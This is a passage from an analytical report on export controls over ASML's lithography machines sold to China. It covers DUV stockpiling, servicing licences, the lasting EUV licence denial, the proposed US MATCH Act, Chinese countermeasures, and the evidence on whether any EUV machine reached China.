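The Dutch government announced its first DUV controls in March 2023, almost six months before they took effect, and ASML could ship some of the controlled machines until the end of that year. The 1970i and 1980i remained free of Dutch control for another eight months. When the government listed them, the rule took effect the day after publication. The American Enterprise Institute calls the period from the American rules of 2022 to September 2024 a two-year window for stockpiling.

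Sales rose strongly during this window. From January to July 2023 China imported $2.58 billion worth of Dutch lithography machines, already more than the $2.36 billion that ASML had projected in sales to China for the whole year, as Shen (2023) reported in the South China Morning Post. The House committee obtained sales data from ASML and calculated the share of its machines, by number, that went to China:

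| Financial year | Immersion DUV | Dry DUV | All lithography machines, including EUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26% | 36% | 29% |
| 2023 | 45% | 52% | 44% |
| 2024 | 70% | 64% | 59% |

ASML sold 129 immersion machines worldwide in 2024, so China's 70% share was about 90 machines. The committee did not publish world totals for 2022 or 2023. If ASML had sold the same number in each of those years, China's share would have been about 34 machines in 2022 and 58 in 2023. These estimates are rough and may be too high, because ASML was expanding its output. It sold 131 immersion machines worldwide in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

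Other published figures seem to conflict with the committee's. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030* puts China's share of units at 41% in 2024 and 33% in 2025. The 2024 figure is hard to reconcile with the number of machines sold. ASML sold 374 DUV machines that year, of which 245 were dry. On the committee's percentages, China bought about 90 immersion and 157 dry machines, or 247 in all. If this was 59% of ASML's total, the company sold about 419 lithography machines, which leaves about 45 for EUV. These numbers are consistent with each other. With a 41% share, China would have bought only about 172 machines.

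The 41% is probably China's share of ASML's revenue from machine sales. China's share is lower by value than by number of machines because it buys no EUV machines, which are by far the most expensive. The committee puts China's share of ASML's 2024 sales revenue at 36%. Quarterly figures can also be misleading. Caixin Global's *ASML sees China sales normalizing in 2026 after backlog fueled surge* (2025) reports that China's share of revenue reached 46% in the third quarter of 2023, when the Dutch order took effect, but was only 29% for the full year.

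ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, attributed the high Chinese sales of 2023 and 2024 to a backlog of orders from 2022, the South China Morning Post reported. Sander Tordoir, an economist quoted in the Centre for European Reform's *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, instead saw a buying spree "before the drawbridge gets pulled up".

Both explanations could be partly right, since a backlog can contain orders from customers who expect restrictions. But a backlog does not easily explain why Chinese firms changed which models they bought. Their orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while those for the newly restricted 2050i and 2100i fell to zero, so they appear to have switched to the best machine still available.

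The first Dutch order also affected only a small part of ASML's Chinese business. In November 2023 the company's China president said the products it could no longer ship there from 2024 accounted for 10% to 15% of its sales in China that year, according to TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023). The 1,400 machines in the title include measuring equipment and all kinds of scanner, so the total is a poor guide to the number of immersion machines.

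### Servicing the machines already sold

According to the American Enterprise Institute, an immersion machine needs specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML often provides it on site in China. Export controls therefore give governments some influence over a machine after its delivery.

The Dutch order covers specially designed parts for the listed machines and the software and technology needed to use them, but it has no separate entry for repair work. For the NXT:2000i and later models, this control began in September 2023 and moved to the EU list in 2025. For the 1970i and 1980i, it began in September 2024 and remains national. ASML therefore needs a licence for much of what its engineers would send or take to China, but the government can grant one, as it can for a complete machine.

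American law is stricter about people, requiring "US persons" to have a licence to support Chinese factories that make advanced chips, which includes servicing their equipment. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security revised this rule, partly to avoid making it too difficult for Americans to work for companies based in allied countries. Separate rules apply to American parts. The bureau has said that its controls on developing chipmaking tools in China do not cover spare parts for a finished machine, but that a supplier must still check whether the factory using the machine makes advanced chips.

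ASML has applied for American licences where it needed them. In 2023 and 2024 it filed several applications that listed its Chinese repair subsidiaries and two chipmakers, SwaySure and SiEn, as recipients. The US government had approved none of those that the House Select Committee on the CCP reviewed. The lack of approval did not necessarily stop the maintenance, because ASML could supply parts and services from the Netherlands under Dutch rules. The company also has a repair centre in Beijing, which news reports say it is upgrading.

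The committee complains that no ally has matched the American restrictions on services, and the American Enterprise Institute wants ASML to stop servicing any machine in China that can produce near-frontier chips. Ending that service would wear down the existing stock of machines as well as limit new purchases, but it would also remove foreign engineers from Chinese factories. In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security cited suppliers' on-site staff as one of the safeguards when a commenter warned that Chinese chipmakers might resell equipment to military producers.

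## Why the arrangement has held, and what strains it

No Dutch government has licensed the export of an EUV machine to China since the first licence lapsed in June 2019. Since then the Netherlands has had four cabinets under three prime ministers, with trade ministers from the social-liberal D66, the centre-right VVD and the nationalist PVV. The American presidency has passed from Donald Trump to Joe Biden and back. The denial survived these changes mainly because it cost ASML and the Netherlands little, while ending it would have meant a fight with Washington. In 2026 members of the US Congress proposed much wider limits on DUV machines. The Dutch government is resisting these limits, which would cost more and take the decision away from the Netherlands.

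The way the denial began also helped it last, because a minister could continue it by doing nothing but could end it only by signing a licence, which the government would then have published. Even a Dutch licence might not have been enough, since ASML says its EUV machines now also need American licences.

### What the denial cost ASML

The figures below for 2019 to 2025 come from ASML's annual reports. Each EUV machine appears in the year ASML booked the revenue, which can be later than the year of delivery. China's share is a percentage of ASML's total sales, including servicing.

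| Year | EUV machines sold worldwide | China's share of total sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 26 | 12% |
| 2020 | 31 | 17% |
| 2021 | 42 | 15% |
| 2022 | 40 | 14% |
| 2023 | 53 | 26% |
| 2024 | 44 | 36% |
| 2025 | 48 | 29% |
| 2026 | year not complete | about 20% (ASML's forecast) |

None of the 284 EUV machines ASML sold from 2019 to 2025 went to China. The company still had €27 billion in revenue from China from 2023 to 2025, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026).

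A common explanation for why the denial has lasted is that it cost little, because other customers bought the EUV machines and China kept buying DUV. This is plainly right for the first few years. SMIC's order was worth about €120 million, or 1% of ASML's sales in 2019. ASML then doubled its yearly EUV sales by 2023 without any Chinese customers. Its revenue from China rose from about €1.4 billion in 2019 to €10.2 billion in 2024, all of it from older kinds of machine, measuring tools and servicing. The denial itself probably caused some of that growth, since a factory without EUV needs more immersion machines to print the same layers.

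The explanation is weaker for later years. ASML sold nine fewer EUV machines in 2024 than in 2023, so it could presumably have built some for China without turning anyone else away. By then Chinese chipmakers were spending heavily on equipment and would surely have wanted more than one. Ten machines at €200 million each would have added €2 billion in sales, equal to 7% of ASML's 2024 total. Some of those sales would have replaced DUV sales, so the denial cost ASML less than that, but the amount was no longer trivial.

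Cost alone also does not explain why the Dutch accepted American requests for controls in 2023 but have resisted the American bill of 2026. The 2023 controls covered immersion machines that made up 10% to 15% of ASML's sales in China, or 3% to 4% of its sales worldwide. The Dutch negotiated those controls and wrote them into Dutch law themselves. The 2026 bill threatens a larger loss, but it also lets Washington impose the controls if the Dutch do not. Because both the potential loss and the threat of imposition are new, we cannot tell from the Dutch resistance which matters more.

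ASML can more easily afford to lose Chinese sales now than it could in 2024. Quell reports that AI demand raised the company's sales to a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that its net profit rose to €5 billion from €2.1 billion a year earlier. The Dutch government is still objecting more loudly than it did in 2024, which suggests that it cares about more than ASML's revenue.

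### Dutch security and Dutch discretion

The Dutch government has never published its reasons for withholding the EUV licence. But the reasons it gave in 2023 for controlling DUV machines, such as keeping Dutch technology out of weapons, apply even more strongly to EUV. The government could hardly license EUV machines now without contradicting itself, so the 2023 order made the EUV denial harder to reverse.

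The Netherlands also depends on the United States for its defence, through NATO, and ASML depends on American parts and customers. A Dutch cabinet that licensed an EUV machine for SMIC would put those relationships at risk for a small gain. Still, the Dutch government does not give way to Washington on everything. In May 2026 it blocked an American takeover of Solvinity, the company that runs the login system for Dutch public services, because it feared US law could give access to data held in the Netherlands (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*).

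Successive ministers have insisted that the Netherlands decides on exports for itself, case by case. This allowed Dutch political parties that disliked American pressure to accept a result that Washington wanted, because the decision was formally Dutch. It also allowed ministers to tell Beijing that they had not banned exports to China.

American governments had little reason to relent. No American company makes lithography scanners for advanced chips, so the lost sales were mostly Dutch. The US government has been less consistent about AI chips, which American companies do make. In November 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, complained that Washington was asking allies for stricter controls while still letting some advanced AI chips go to China, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

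### China's countermeasures

China's known response to the original EUV denial was diplomatic. Its ambassador warned in January 2020 that relations would suffer, but no trade measure against the Netherlands followed. China has since restricted exports of several materials that Western industry needs, and commentators often describe all of these restrictions as retaliation for chip controls. The timing suggests a link to lithography for only some of them:

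| Date | Chinese measure | What came just before | Link to lithography controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium exports | The Dutch order on immersion machines | Probable |
| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | New US controls on chips and chipmaking tools | Partial |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | US tariffs | None apparent |
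| October 2025 | Wider rare-earth controls, with individual review for advanced chip uses | A US rule extending restrictions to subsidiaries of listed firms | Indirect |
| October 2025 | Block on exports from the Chinese plant of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker | Dutch intervention in Nexperia, which has a Chinese owner | None |

Gallium and germanium are used in some kinds of chip, infrared optics and fibre-optic cable, and China produces nearly all of the world's gallium. On 3 July 2023, ten days after the Dutch minister signed the order on immersion machines, China's commerce ministry announced that exporting either metal would require a licence. The ministry said the rule was not aimed at any particular country. The Dutch order was probably one cause among several, since American chip controls had been in force since the previous October and Japan was about to introduce its own controls on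 chipmaking equipment.

China's export ban of December 2024 came one day after the United States extended its foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking tools and restricted many more Chinese firms. The ban applied only to exports to the United States, even though the Dutch had tightened their own DUV controls three months earlier. China evidently saw Washington as the main opponent.

China's rare-earth controls were mostly part of the trade war. China introduced the first set in response to tariffs, though the licence requirement applied to buyers everywhere, including in Europe. The October set could have affected lithography directly, because it provided for individual review of exports used to make advanced chips or chipmaking equipment. China suspended that set in November 2025 as part of a truce with the United States.

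In the Nexperia case, which did not involve ASML, a Chinese export block left carmakers around the world short of simple chips within weeks. Gore-Langton suggests that a large part of the world's chip production could stall in a similar way if ASML stopped maintaining its machines in China.

China has also had a reason for restraint. Until now its chipmakers have been able to buy many of ASML's DUV machines and have them serviced. A harsh measure against the Netherlands might have ended both the sales and the servicing. In late November 2026, the Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers still issued a joint declaration in Beijing that, as Ma reports, reaffirmed the importance of their dialogue on export controls.

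### The MATCH Act, clause by clause

The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* would give American officials a deadline for getting allies to adopt matching controls. The most detailed version is the U.S. Senate's, which Republicans Ricketts and Risch and Democrats Kim and Schumer introduced on 13 April 2026.

The bill covers all immersion DUV machines, including the older models that the Netherlands now licenses case by case. It also covers several kinds of etching and deposition equipment, and anything that already needs a licence for export to China, which includes EUV machines. American officials would have to add any other tool or component unless a "country of concern" (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea) can make it well enough and in sufficient volume. The volume is sufficient if it meets 75% of those countries' demand, and the quality is good enough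 if a leading chipmaker elsewhere would be as willing to use the tool as the market leader's. Few Chinese machines would pass this test, so the list could grow to include dry DUV machines.

A second set of restrictions depends on the buyer. It covers every advanced-chip factory with a Chinese owner or operator. It also covers all facilities, whatever they make, belonging to the chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and Huawei. The restrictions extend to Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment and to firms that have joint ventures or research agreements with any of these companies. The bill exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China from the countrywide controls.

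To align under the Senate bill, allies would have to require export licences and adopt a policy of refusing them. This conflicts with the Dutch practice of judging each case. The Dutch minister can currently license an older immersion machine for a factory that makes only 28 nm chips, but under the bill Washington would treat a policy of granting such licences as a failure to align.

**Servicing.** The same policy of refusal would apply to maintenance, which is defined to cover installation, repair, software updates, training and troubleshooting, whether done on site or remotely. The policy would include machines that ASML sold legally years ago. At the listed factories, it would apply to any equipment that the United States can bring under its jurisdiction.

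American diplomats would have to start work at once, and could use incentives as well as pressure with allies. Within 150 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce and State Departments would have to certify, for each ally that makes this equipment, either that it has adopted controls with the same practical effect or that diplomacy has failed and further delay would harm American security. The departments could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally was already taking concrete steps.

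If an ally does not align its controls, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to the ally's equipment. The bill gives it several ways to do this, including claiming jurisdiction over any machine with American content, or over any machine containing a chip presumed to have been designed or made with American technology. The second criterion would cover practically every modern machine. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that a company that kept servicing machines in breach of the rule could in theory face fines, seizure of assets and the loss of access to American technology.

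The Commerce Department could lift its controls once an ally had introduced equivalent ones. If the department later found that the ally had weakened them, it would have to restore the American controls within 60 days.

The 150-day deadline would encourage Chinese firms to stockpile, as they did when they bought heavily between the announcement of the Dutch controls in 2023 and their entry into force. To address this risk, the bill would require officials to report what they had done to prevent stockpiling before they could extend the deadline.

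A milder version exists in the House. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, drafted it in June as an addition to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) differs from the Senate bill in several ways:

| | Senate bill | House amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days |
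| Export licences | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at listed factories | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with no explicit order to refuse it |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

A presumption of denial leaves room for exceptions that a policy of denial would hardly allow. The House amendment also does not name Hua Hong or Huawei, and it covers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC by name only if they were already under American controls on 1 January 2026. But it keeps the main mechanism, which requires the United States to act if allies do not align in time.

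### Its path through Congress

The House version was introduced on 2 April 2026. AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) lists 19 Republican and 9 Democratic co-sponsors. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April by 36 votes to 8, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports it. Neither chamber has since passed it as a standalone bill.

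Its sponsors instead want to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, which is a reliable way to pass other measures because Congress passes it every year. The House passed its defence bill in July by only 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). It is unclear whether that bill included Baumgartner's amendment. In the Senate, a stronger version of the MATCH Act is reportedly part of the manager's amendment, a package of changes that the committee's leaders put together. American Compass and two other conservative groups have urged the House leadership to keep it in the final text.

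Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that support has grown since November, when press reports linked Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia to a person whom American officials suspect of spying for China. Huang disputes that suspicion, and the affair does not concern lithography, but it has made lawmakers keener to act on Chinese access to chip technology in general.

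As of 5 December 2026, the MATCH Act was not law. Members of Congress were still trying to include it in the final defence bill before the year-end recess, according to a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). If they fail, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress in January. The White House has told European officials that the bill is Congress's initiative, which leaves the administration's position open.

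### The sponsors' case

The bill's supporters argue that China buys from American allies the equipment it cannot buy from the United States. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), a campaign group's endorsement, calls this the "allied gap". American toolmakers are barred from selling to or servicing certain Chinese factories, but their Dutch and Japanese competitors are not. American companies therefore lose sales, and the equipment still reaches China.

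The sponsors also want the controls to cover whole companies, not only individual factories. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* describes their concern that firms such as SMIC can order a machine for an older plant and later move it to a more advanced one. Immersion machines are well suited to this because the same model can print 28 nm chips in one factory and 7 nm chips in another. The Dutch system relies on officials to assess the risk before export and on the buyer to keep its promise afterwards.

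Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in April that China cannot make its own chips without these tools. That may be true of new factories for advanced chips, but China already has hundreds of DUV machines and makes 7 nm chips with them. Only the bill's servicing clause could affect those machines.

Sponsors can also point out that the Dutch took almost two years after the American rules of October 2022 to extend their controls to every immersion model. According to ChinaTalk, Congress now thinks this grace period is over.

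### The objections

Sjoerdsma went to Washington in June to lobby against the bill. "Export control simply works best when countries cooperate out of conviction," he said afterwards, according to NL Times. In November he told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China if the bill passed. He is working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop it. If it becomes law, the Dutch government will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU, Ma reports, citing Reuters.

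Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" and objected that it was unilateral, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) in People's Daily Online, another Chinese state publication. The Dutch foreign ministry used the words "unacceptable between partners".

Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which cites POLITICO. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, joined by video and heard the complaints. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said afterwards that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed". He added that European controls work, that there is no leakage, and that the EU is willing to coordinate more closely with Washington as an equal.

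Germany has its own reasons to object, because the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML. Zeiss warned that the measures would burden European companies disproportionately. During the dispute over the first EUV licence, one Dutch MP called for a common position with Germany and France, and the MATCH Act has produced something close to that.

ASML's executives argue that the restrictions would backfire by pushing Chinese companies to develop rival machines faster. The company has an obvious interest in making this argument, which does not make it wrong. Estimates of what it would lose vary:

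- IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion.
- The Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad estimates that the machines the bill targets account for about a fifth of ASML's expected revenue in 2026.
- The bank JPMorgan expects a reduction of 10% in ASML's revenue in 2028.

ASML's forecast for China's share of its total sales in 2026 is also a fifth. The newspaper's estimate therefore appears to be based on ASML losing nearly all its sales in China, and so does the $9 billion figure, given the company's current rate of sales. JPMorgan's lower estimate fits better with the bill's exemption for foreign-owned factories, although the bank may also expect China's share to fall even without the bill.

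The servicing clause would affect a profitable and steady part of ASML's business. Servicing and upgrading installed machines brought in €3.3 billion worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, 28% of the company's sales.

China sees the MATCH Act as an attack on its companies and an attempt to impose American law outside the United States. Its commerce ministry warned in April that the bill would disrupt global chip supply chains and that China would take "necessary measures" if it passed. On 7 April the State Council, China's cabinet, issued regulations that allow countermeasures against foreign laws with unlawful extraterritorial effect. The bill had been introduced in the House only five days earlier, too soon for the regulations to have been drafted in response. But China could use them against companies that comply with the MATCH Act, so ASML could be penalized in one country for obeying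 the law of the other.

### A quarrel over DUV and over who decides

The Netherlands moved closer to the United States on chip policy during the trip on which Sjoerdsma lobbied against the bill. On 23 June 2026 he signed a declaration joining Pax Silica, an American-led alliance that coordinates supply chains for chips and AI to reduce reliance on China. Washington had launched it the previous December, and Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia were already members. The Dutch had attended the launch but waited to sign alongside other Europeans. The European Commission joined the same day.

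The two actions are consistent. Gore-Langton reports that the cabinet hoped presenting itself as a reliable partner would persuade Congress that ASML's existing restrictions were enough. The Dutch government accepts that China should not get the most advanced chipmaking technology, but it disagrees with Congress about which less advanced machines to restrict and whose officials should set the limits.

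EUV hardly features in this dispute. Sjoerdsma, Jetten and Šefčovič have not asked for permission to sell EUV machines to China, and ASML's executives have been defending their DUV business. When the US commerce secretary alleged in June that one of ASML's most sophisticated machines had reached China, the company denied it and did not defend such a sale. China has not accepted the restriction on EUV sales, but no government that could supply or block the machines is publicly trying to end it.

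The dispute could still affect EUV. The Senate bill covers every machine that already needs a licence for China, so it would turn the Dutch practice of not granting EUV licences into a policy of denial backed by American law. Deliveries would stay at zero, but a Dutch government could no longer license any EUV machine for China without triggering American controls. If states negotiated a cap that allowed China a limited number of EUV machines, Congress would probably have to change that law before ASML could ship any.

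## How anyone knows that no EUV machine is in China

The claim that China has no EUV machine rests mainly on ASML's records. The company says it has never shipped one there and knows where all its machines are. The Dutch government has part of the evidence because it decides on export licences, but no outside body has published a count. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML that one of its EUV machines might be operating in China, and the company had no way to prove otherwise.

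### What ASML would notice

EUV machines are easy to track because ASML makes few of them. It sold 284 from 2019 to 2025. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expects it to ship about 65 of the standard model in 2026, a little more than one a week. ASML builds each machine to order, and only a handful of large chipmakers buy them. In an interview that AIChief republished, Fouquet said that every EUV machine ASML had shipped was either in use at a customer, where ASML tracks it, or back with ASML and dismantled.

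An EUV machine in China would therefore have to be missing from a factory somewhere else. The owner could hardly overlook the loss of a machine worth $150 million or more. ASML also points out that a machine is about the size of a school bus and weighs about 180 tonnes (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). Its size would make it very hard to remove from a factory in secret. Size is less of an obstacle at a border, because a dismantled machine travels in crates, and a customs officer who opened one crate would see only some of the parts.

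The buyer would then have to get the machine working. ASML's engineers normally install it, and the plan for SMIC's machine in 2019 allowed about half a year for this. Fouquet told Loizos (2026), in *The US says ASML's top chip tool may be in China*, that ASML set up an internal firewall years ago that gives only some employees access to EUV technology, documents and training, and excludes its staff in China. The buyer would have to find experienced people elsewhere, perhaps among former ASML employees.

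A working machine also needs constant servicing, with parts and software from ASML. If a customer secretly passed a machine on, ASML would see that it no longer needed servicing at its old site, or that the customer was ordering parts for a machine it no longer had. These signs would reveal a machine in production much more reliably than one in a laboratory, because engineers who wanted to take a machine apart and copy it would not need ASML to keep it running.

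ASML's management is unlikely to approve an illegal sale of an EUV machine to China, because a single sale would put all of the company's revenue there at risk. ASML expects that revenue to be about €9 billion in 2026, more than twenty times the price of its most expensive EUV machine. This reasoning applies less to a customer, a dealer or an individual employee.

### Who else sees the records

| Record | What it could reveal | Who has it | What the public can see |
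|---|---|---|---|
| Orders and deliveries | A machine without a known buyer | ASML | Yearly totals and sales by region |
| Export licences | A shipment to an unapproved buyer | ASML and the Dutch government | Licences granted, but no details of refusals |
| Installation and servicing | A machine that has moved or stopped running | ASML and the customer | Nothing |
| Parts and software | Orders that do not match the machines on site | ASML and the customer, plus the Dutch government where an item needs a licence | Nothing |

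The Dutch government is the only outside body known to see some of these records routinely. It can check whether ASML applied to send an EUV machine or a controlled part to a given buyer. In 2024 it told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, that its wider licence requirement also covered servicing and specific spare parts for less advanced machines. It should therefore see much of what ASML sends to Chinese factories for maintenance. But a licence covers only the export, and does not provide for Dutch officials to check five years later that a machine sent to a Taiwanese factory is still there.

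Outsiders cannot see the government's files. After a Dutch broadcaster reported that Russia was using old ASML machines to make chips for weapons, members of parliament asked how many of the company's machines were operating in Russia. The cabinet told the Tweede Kamer (2024) that it could not give their number or type, because a company's past exports are confidential business information.

American legislators had no shared register to consult either. In November 2024 the House committee on China asked five technology companies for information, which a Dutch newspaper headline described as Congress demanding to see ASML's exports to China (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)*, 2024). The committee had to rely on sales figures it got from ASML.

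In a reply to the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur, ASML (2025) wrote that suppliers cannot assess whether a Chinese chipmaker belongs under export controls, and that national security is a matter for governments. Governments therefore decide who may have the machines, although ASML has the best information on where they are.

### The allegation of June 2026

On 19 June 2026 Bloomberg reported that Lutnick had told senior ASML executives, in a series of meetings, that he feared a complete EUV machine had reached China. Senior officials who asked not to be named made a separate allegation that ASML had shipped EUV-related components and transport equipment there.

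The officials claimed to have evidence of the component shipments. They refused to show it to Bloomberg, citing its sensitivity, and Loizos writes that they apparently refused to show it to ASML too. The Commerce Department did not answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had any proof of a complete machine in China. Gore-Langton notes that American officials had voiced similar suspicions before, also without producing evidence.

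ASML denied both allegations, saying it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, nor any component, module or equipment "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine" (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*). A spokesperson also complained that earlier "unfounded rumours" had damaged the company's reputation (NL Times, *US commerce secretary raises concerns over reports ASML machine reached China*, 2026).

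Some parts might fit both EUV and DUV machines, and the same transport equipment might serve both, so these items might not count as "specially designed" for EUV. The Dutch order on chipmaking equipment uses the same test to decide which parts need a licence, so ASML could have legally sent such items to China for its DUV customers. An American official could still have called them EUV-related. Both sides would then be telling the truth about the components, but neither has said publicly which items it means. ASML's denial also covers only its own shipments, not anything that suppliers, dealers or customers may have sent.

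The Dutch foreign ministry responded that all equipment, components and technology on its control lists need a licence, and that it enforces this rule very strictly. A few days later, trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma met Lutnick in Washington, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026). In public, Sjoerdsma talked mostly about the MATCH Act, and NL Times mentioned the missing machine only as background to that dispute.

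Hoogeveen, a member of the Dutch parliament, asked the government on 23 June whether it had known of the allegation, whether the Americans had shared evidence, and whether it saw any reason to believe them. Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (2026), an internal memo that accompanied the draft answers, describes the Bloomberg article as sharing "rumours". Sjoerdsma replied on 10 July that the authorities act when their enforcement work gives them reason to, and that they had no such reason at that moment. He declined to say whether Washington had shared any information or to assess ASML's statement.

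His reply is mildly reassuring, since three weeks after the report Dutch officials had apparently found nothing that called for action. But he did not say whether they had looked at ASML's records or checked any machines. On 28 July Reuters still described EUV machines as tools that China "cannot currently make or obtain" (Sterling, *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*). The US government does not appear to have published its evidence, and has not publicly withdrawn the allegation.

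### Why ASML could not settle the matter

ASML could have published a list of its EUV machines and their locations. That would have revealed its customers' production capacity, and a sceptic would still have had to take the company's word for it. Its customers could have confirmed the list, but they were not obliged to. There was also no inspector whom both governments had agreed to trust.

Each side had a reason to want its version believed, though that doesn't show that either was lying. ASML had its Chinese sales and its reputation to protect. The American government wanted something from ASML and the Dutch, since Congress was debating tighter controls on DUV machines. Loizos adds that Lutnick's department had agreed in late 2025 to invest up to $150 million in xLight, an American company developing a new light source for EUV machines.

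The allegation was harder to answer because it was vague. If Lutnick had publicly named a serial number, ASML could have said which factory had that machine, and the owner could have shown it to a visitor. If he had named a site in China, the Chinese government could have been asked to open it. But no rule obliged Lutnick to give such details, or ASML, its customers or China to respond to them, and nobody was responsible for deciding whether the allegation was true. States negotiating a cap would have to agree on a procedure for such challenges.

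The United States could still check much of this claim without entering China. ASML sells EUV machines to a few companies, and the largest have their factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. American officials could compare ASML's production records with the machines at those factories and the ones ASML has taken back. If every machine ASML has built were accounted for, none could be in China. Neither the American nor the Dutch government has said publicly that it has tried this.

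### Parts, people and secrets

Even a perfect count of ASML's machines would miss most of the ways EUV technology can reach China. A single part in an ordinary crate is far easier to hide than a 180-tonne machine.

China's own EUV prototype reportedly contains parts salvaged from older ASML machines and second-hand parts made by ASML's suppliers. According to the AI Futures Project, which draws on Reuters' reporting, networks of intermediary companies hid the buyer's identity. The prototype also includes parts from Canon and Nikon.

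The project's summary does not specify which kind of ASML machine the salvaged parts came from. China owns hundreds of ASML's DUV machines and can take them apart. If the parts came from those, Fouquet's account of the EUV machines could be entirely correct. If they came from EUV machines, someone must have let them go while repairing or dismantling a machine. ASML might then know where every machine is but not where every part is.

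ASML's exclusive contracts with its core suppliers do not bind a dealer who gets hold of a part some other way. Export law does cover dealers, so a company that sends a specially designed EUV component from the EU to China without a licence breaks the law whoever its customer claims to be. But customs officers can act only if they recognise the part, and an intermediary has a strong incentive to mislabel it or route it through another country.

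Former employees can take knowledge to China without any shipment. People in the Chinese project told Reuters that their prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without the knowledge of former ASML staff. One former ASML researcher, Lin Nan, now leads a team working on light sources at the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics. ASML's firewall can keep its current staff in China away from EUV technology, but it can't stop former engineers from using what they learned at headquarters. Privacy law limits how closely ASML can track former employees, and the company has trouble enforcing their contracts once they are in China.

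An engineer who takes a job in China can breach export controls by handing over controlled technical documents without a licence, but taking the job is not itself a breach. Outsiders can rarely tell whether an engineer has only taken the job or has also handed over documents, since the engineer may pass on a useful design choice in conversation and leave no document behind.

The evidence of theft is firmer because some of it comes from a court or from ASML itself. In 2018 a US court found that a competitor founded by former ASML staff had stolen the company's secrets. Another former employee took secrets to China, though ASML thought the incident was unlikely to be material to its business. The AI Futures Project reports that China has also hacked ASML and related institutions several times, and that ASML noted more frequent attacks in its 2023 annual report. ASML monitors its systems and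 restricts access to sensitive information, but the project expects that a determined effort with state support would outmatch the company.

The prototype might also explain the American concern. A source who told US intelligence about an EUV machine in China might have meant one that Chinese engineers had built partly from ASML's parts, though no public evidence shows that this happened. Such a report would be accurate even if ASML had never lost a machine, and an inspector who counted only ASML's deliveries would find nothing wrong.

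### How strong the evidence is

ASML has nearly conclusive evidence about complete machines, because it built them all, services them, and can compare its production records with what its engineers find at each site. The Dutch government has good evidence about exports from the EU, but relies on ASML and its customers to know what happened to the machines afterwards. American officials may have intelligence that nobody else has seen, but they will not show any, so their allegation gives others little reason to change their minds.

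The public largely has to take ASML's word that no EUV machine is in China, though Chinese chipmakers' behaviour provides some independent support. SMIC has been trying to make 5 nm chips with DUV machines and has apparently not reached a viable yield. It would hardly keep trying if it had several working EUV machines, so a secret EUV production line in China is very unlikely.

A single machine in a laboratory is harder to rule out this way, because it would have no visible effect on China's chip output. It would also need much less help from ASML than a machine in production, and it could still be very valuable to engineers who wanted to copy it. The best evidence against it is that every EUV machine has an owner who would notice if it disappeared, and no owner or government has publicly reported one missing. However, some EUV parts and know-how have almost certainly reached China.

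## What the denial did to Chinese chip production

SMIC has made 7 nm chips without EUV machines since 2022, and it now makes them for Huawei's phones and many of its AI processors. It has not matched the 5 nm process that TSMC began using in 2020. Epoch AI, a research group, projects that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power in 2026 as its American competitor Nvidia. The lack of EUV machines explains only part of this gap. China already has far more immersion scanners than it needs to print Huawei's AI chips, and a shortage of memory probably limits Huawei's output more than lithography does.

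### From 7 nm towards 5 nm

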